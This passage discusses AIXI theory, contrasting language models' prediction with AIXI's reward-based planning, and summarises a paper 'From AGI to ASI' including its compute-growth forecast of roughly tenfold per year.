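In the same discussion, someone from AIXI Labs called large language models the best known approximation to AIXI. The description fits their predictions better than their choices. A language model is trained to predict a very wide range of data accurately, so it somewhat resembles the universal mixture. But AIXI also compares every available plan by its expected reward, which a trained network need not do. The network may behave in ways that earned reward during training without representing reward. AIXI Labs intends to develop theory that explains such models, and has said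 it will not advocate training them to be more like AIXI.

*From AGI to ASI* gives AIXI a smaller role, although Hutter, Legg and Wyeth co-wrote it. It places machine intelligence on a continuum with universal AI at the far end, and uses that theoretically understood endpoint to give its discussion of superintelligence some formal grounding. The endpoint still depends on the choice of universal machine.

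*From AGI to ASI* bases its quantitative forecasts on estimates of growth in computing, not on AIXI's definition. It estimates that the computing power available per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by a factor of 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which it rounds down to a tenfold increase in effective computing power each year, or a factor of ten billion over a decade. AIXI also does not determine how much more capable this computing power will make AI systems. The paper treats that as an open question, with answers ranging from slow, steady improvement to growth that accelerates as AI systems speed up AI research.
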